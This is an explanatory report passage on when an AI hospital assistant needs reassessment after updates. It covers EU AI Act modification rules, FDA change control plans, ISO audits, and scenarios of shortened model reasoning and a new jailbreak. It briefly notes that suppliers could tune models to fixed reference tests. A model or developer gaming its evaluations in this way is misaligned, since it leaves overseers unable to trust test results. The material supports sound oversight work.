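A substantial modification requires a new assessment. The Act defines such a modification as a change after the system's release that was not foreseen or planned in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as an example. Changes caused by a system continuing to learn in use are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and they were part of the original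 assessment.

A provider can therefore avoid some later assessments by writing a broad first one. In one of CERRE's examples, the seller of a recruitment tool replaces the general-purpose model inside it, which significantly changes the tool's accuracy. Whether this is a substantial modification depends on whether the original assessment anticipated the replacement. The definition of substantial modification has no numerical threshold, and the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on it when CERRE published its paper in June 2026.

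Customers can also trigger the rule. An organisation that substantially modifies another organisation's high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. If the hospital had bought its assistant from a software company, its IT department could have made the hospital the provider by lowering the reasoning level in August. CERRE notes that the Act does not appear to require the new provider to tell the original one.

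None of this is binding yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, which include emergency patient triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. If a model of system is already on the market by the date that applies to it, its provider can keep selling it without a new certificate until the provider significantly changes the design. This gives providers a reason to leave old systems unchanged or to describe their changes as minor.

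The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to plan how they will monitor those systems after release. The same regulation dropped the idea of a compulsory template for these plans. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

#### The Code of Practice

A general-purpose model usually has no conformity assessment for a particular use, so there is no approved baseline to compare an update with. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, has examined how to measure whether a modified model behaves differently enough to count as a new one. One approach compares the original and modified models' capabilities or their answers to individual questions, and the other uses indirect measures of how the developer altered the model.

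The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet the Act's duties for these models. Its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models and addresses large-scale dangers, such as help with biological weapons. Developers that sign the code must update a model's safety report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their justification for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. Those grounds could include a new capability, a serious incident, or evidence that the original tests were misleading.

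Developers must also make particular people responsible for this work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance.

#### Change control plans in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve certain changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with the device. FDA staff explained in the webinar *Final Guidance* (2025) that a plan has three parts: a description of each change, the methods and acceptance criteria for making it, and an assessment of its benefits and risks.

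If the plan lists a change that the manufacturer later wants to make, and the manufacturer has followed the plan's methods and met its criteria, it can release the update and keep a record without asking the FDA again. Otherwise, it has to work out under the ordinary rules whether the change needs a new submission, and in most cases it will.

The FDA's example is an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan lets the manufacturer retrain the software to work faster, provided that its accuracy stays above a set level. A version that is 20% faster and equally accurate needs no new submission. The manufacturer would need one to use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug, because the plan does not mention that change.

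To guard against many small changes adding up, the policy requires the manufacturer to compare each planned change with the original device, not with the latest version, and to assess the combined effect of all the changes. Staff also recommend that a plan include only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. A plan that covered "any update by the model's supplier" would probably not qualify.

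The current guidance dates from August 2025 and covers AI-enabled devices in general. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper about devices that use generative AI. Manufacturers may need to monitor the underlying foundation model as well as their own product, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval and rely more on monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). The discussion paper creates no new requirements, and comments closed on 19 October.

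#### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. An outside auditor checks, for example, whether the organisation assesses risks, assigns responsibilities and monitors its systems. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller surveillance audit at least once a year in between.

These audits can reveal that a hospital has stopped following its own monitoring plan, but they do not retest the assistant. A supplier could keep its ISO certificate through a dozen model updates, even if one of them made finding A false. The certificate is useful evidence that somebody is responsible for noticing such a change, but it cannot replace any of the four findings.

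### Capability, drift and component triggers

Abraham and Bucknall argue that terms such as "material change" leave suppliers too much freedom to decide what to disclose. They propose three triggers, each with its own consequence:

- A capability trigger applies when a model's benchmark results shift beyond a set threshold, its refusals on a fixed set of safety tests change significantly, or it gains a dangerous capability. The supplier must then evaluate the model again in full.
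- A drift trigger applies when answers to a large set of prompts move beyond a calibrated threshold, for example because the model follows a required format less often. The supplier must update its documentation.
- A component trigger applies when the supplier changes a part such as the system prompt, a filter, retrieval, routing, tools or the amount of reasoning. The supplier must log and disclose the change by a fixed deadline.

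The component trigger would help the hospital most, because it does not depend on anyone detecting a change in behaviour. The hospital could use a dated "filter updated" entry to decide when to run its own tests and which to run first. The entry would also cost the supplier much less than a new evaluation.

The other two triggers need thresholds. Abraham and Bucknall state that their thresholds are only illustrative, and they leave open which behaviours matter and how much change is too much.

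Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that suppliers could tune their models to the reference tests, as they could to any fixed set of probes. They suggest rotating the tests or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, but accept that this would only reduce the problem. They also expect suppliers to resist the proposal because it would increase their costs and their exposure to audits.

### Retesting every change

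Frequent full retests take a lot of staff time. If a pharmacist needs two minutes to check each of finding B's 1,000 answers, one full retest takes 33 hours. The hospital corrects its drug reference every week, so a full retest after each correction would take about 1,700 hours a year, roughly one pharmacist's full-time job.

A strict rule can also make patients less safe by delaying repairs. If somebody publishes a jailbreak on a Friday evening and the hospital must finish every test before it changes the filter, the assistant stays vulnerable all weekend. CERRE warns that too broad a definition of substantial modification would discourage companies from improving their systems. CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series and would benefit from a narrower definition, although CERRE states that the views are the author's own.

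But exempting every small change carries its own risk. Suppose each one has a 1% chance of making a finding false without anyone noticing. After 20 changes, the chance that at least one has done so is

$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%$$

CERRE suggests checking periodically whether a series of minor updates adds up to a substantial modification. The hospital could run a targeted test after each change and the full set every three months, always comparing the results with those from March. With 20 changes a year, about five would come between full runs. If the full run catches faults that had gone unnoticed, the chance of such a fault arising before the next run would stay below 5%. The four full runs would take a pharmacist 133 hours a year.

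Urgent repairs need a separate rule. The hospital could let a safety fix go live after a short test, with an approval that expires in seven days unless the remaining tests affected by the fix are complete. Without an expiry date, the approval could easily become permanent.

### The supplier shortens the model's reasoning

Suppose the supplier cuts the model's reasoning at the "medium" setting by about half, without changing the model's name. The hospital might first notice faster replies or a smaller bill, since suppliers usually charge for reasoning.

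The filter behind finding D runs before the model, so the hospital does not need to retest D if the filter's settings and its results on a few old prompts are unchanged. It does have to rerun A, B and C. Suppose the results for A and B are much the same, but the assistant now passes on only 291 of the 300 emergencies. The hospital should immediately start sending messages about symptoms to a nurse, then try the "high" setting. The new "high" may not be equivalent to the old "medium", so the hospital can't treat this change as restoring the March configuration and has to run A, B and C again before lifting the restriction.

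If the AI Act's high-risk rules already applied, nine missed emergencies would be strong evidence that the change affected the system's accuracy, and so its compliance. Unless the provider had anticipated shorter reasoning in the original assessment, it would probably need a new assessment. If all 300 messages had reached a nurse, the same change might have counted as routine maintenance. So someone has to run the tests to find out whether the law requires a new assessment.

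If the US FDA regulated the assistant as a device, its manufacturer could have planned for this. As with the faster cancer detector, a plan might allow less reasoning as long as the assistant still sent a set share of emergencies to a nurse. The plan would help only if the manufacturer could test the new version before patients used it, which is impossible when a supplier changes the model without notice.

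The other rules would do less. Shorter reasoning is unlikely to increase the large-scale dangers that the Code of Practice covers. The ISO certificate would stay valid, though the next surveillance audit might examine how the hospital responded. Abraham and Bucknall's component trigger would require the supplier to disclose the change, but their capability trigger would detect the missed emergencies only if the reference tests included some.

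### A new jailbreak appears

When a new jailbreak circulates and the assistant is unchanged, restoring the March configuration doesn't help, because the jailbreak works on it too. The hospital should search its logs for earlier uses of the method and update the filter. Before the new filter goes live, the hospital can test it on the new jailbreak, D's 200 old prompts, C's 300 emergencies and B's 1,000 questions. This takes little time because nobody has to read answers. Finding A can follow within the seven days.

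The issuer should keep D's original result but add that it does not cover the new method. If the filter cannot reliably block the jailbreak, the hospital may have to stop the assistant from discussing controlled drugs, or suspend the assistant entirely.

The jailbreak alone would not be a substantial modification under the AI Act, because nobody has modified the system. It would not require a new FDA submission for a changed device either, and it would meet none of Abraham and Bucknall's triggers unless somebody added it to the reference tests. The Code of Practice could require a developer to reconsider its safety case, but only if the jailbreak gave access to something far more dangerous than advice about painkillers. For the hospital's assistant, the relevant legal duty would be post-market monitoring under the AI Act, once that duty applies.

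Repairing the filter does change the system. Under the AI Act, a repair that only blocks more attacks would probably count as maintenance, but one that also blocked emergencies could be a substantial modification. A US manufacturer's change control plan could not have described a fix for an unknown attack in much detail, so the manufacturer would have to check whether the repair needed a new submission. Rules triggered only by changes to the system can therefore place more demands on a hospital that repairs the weakness than on one that leaves it open.
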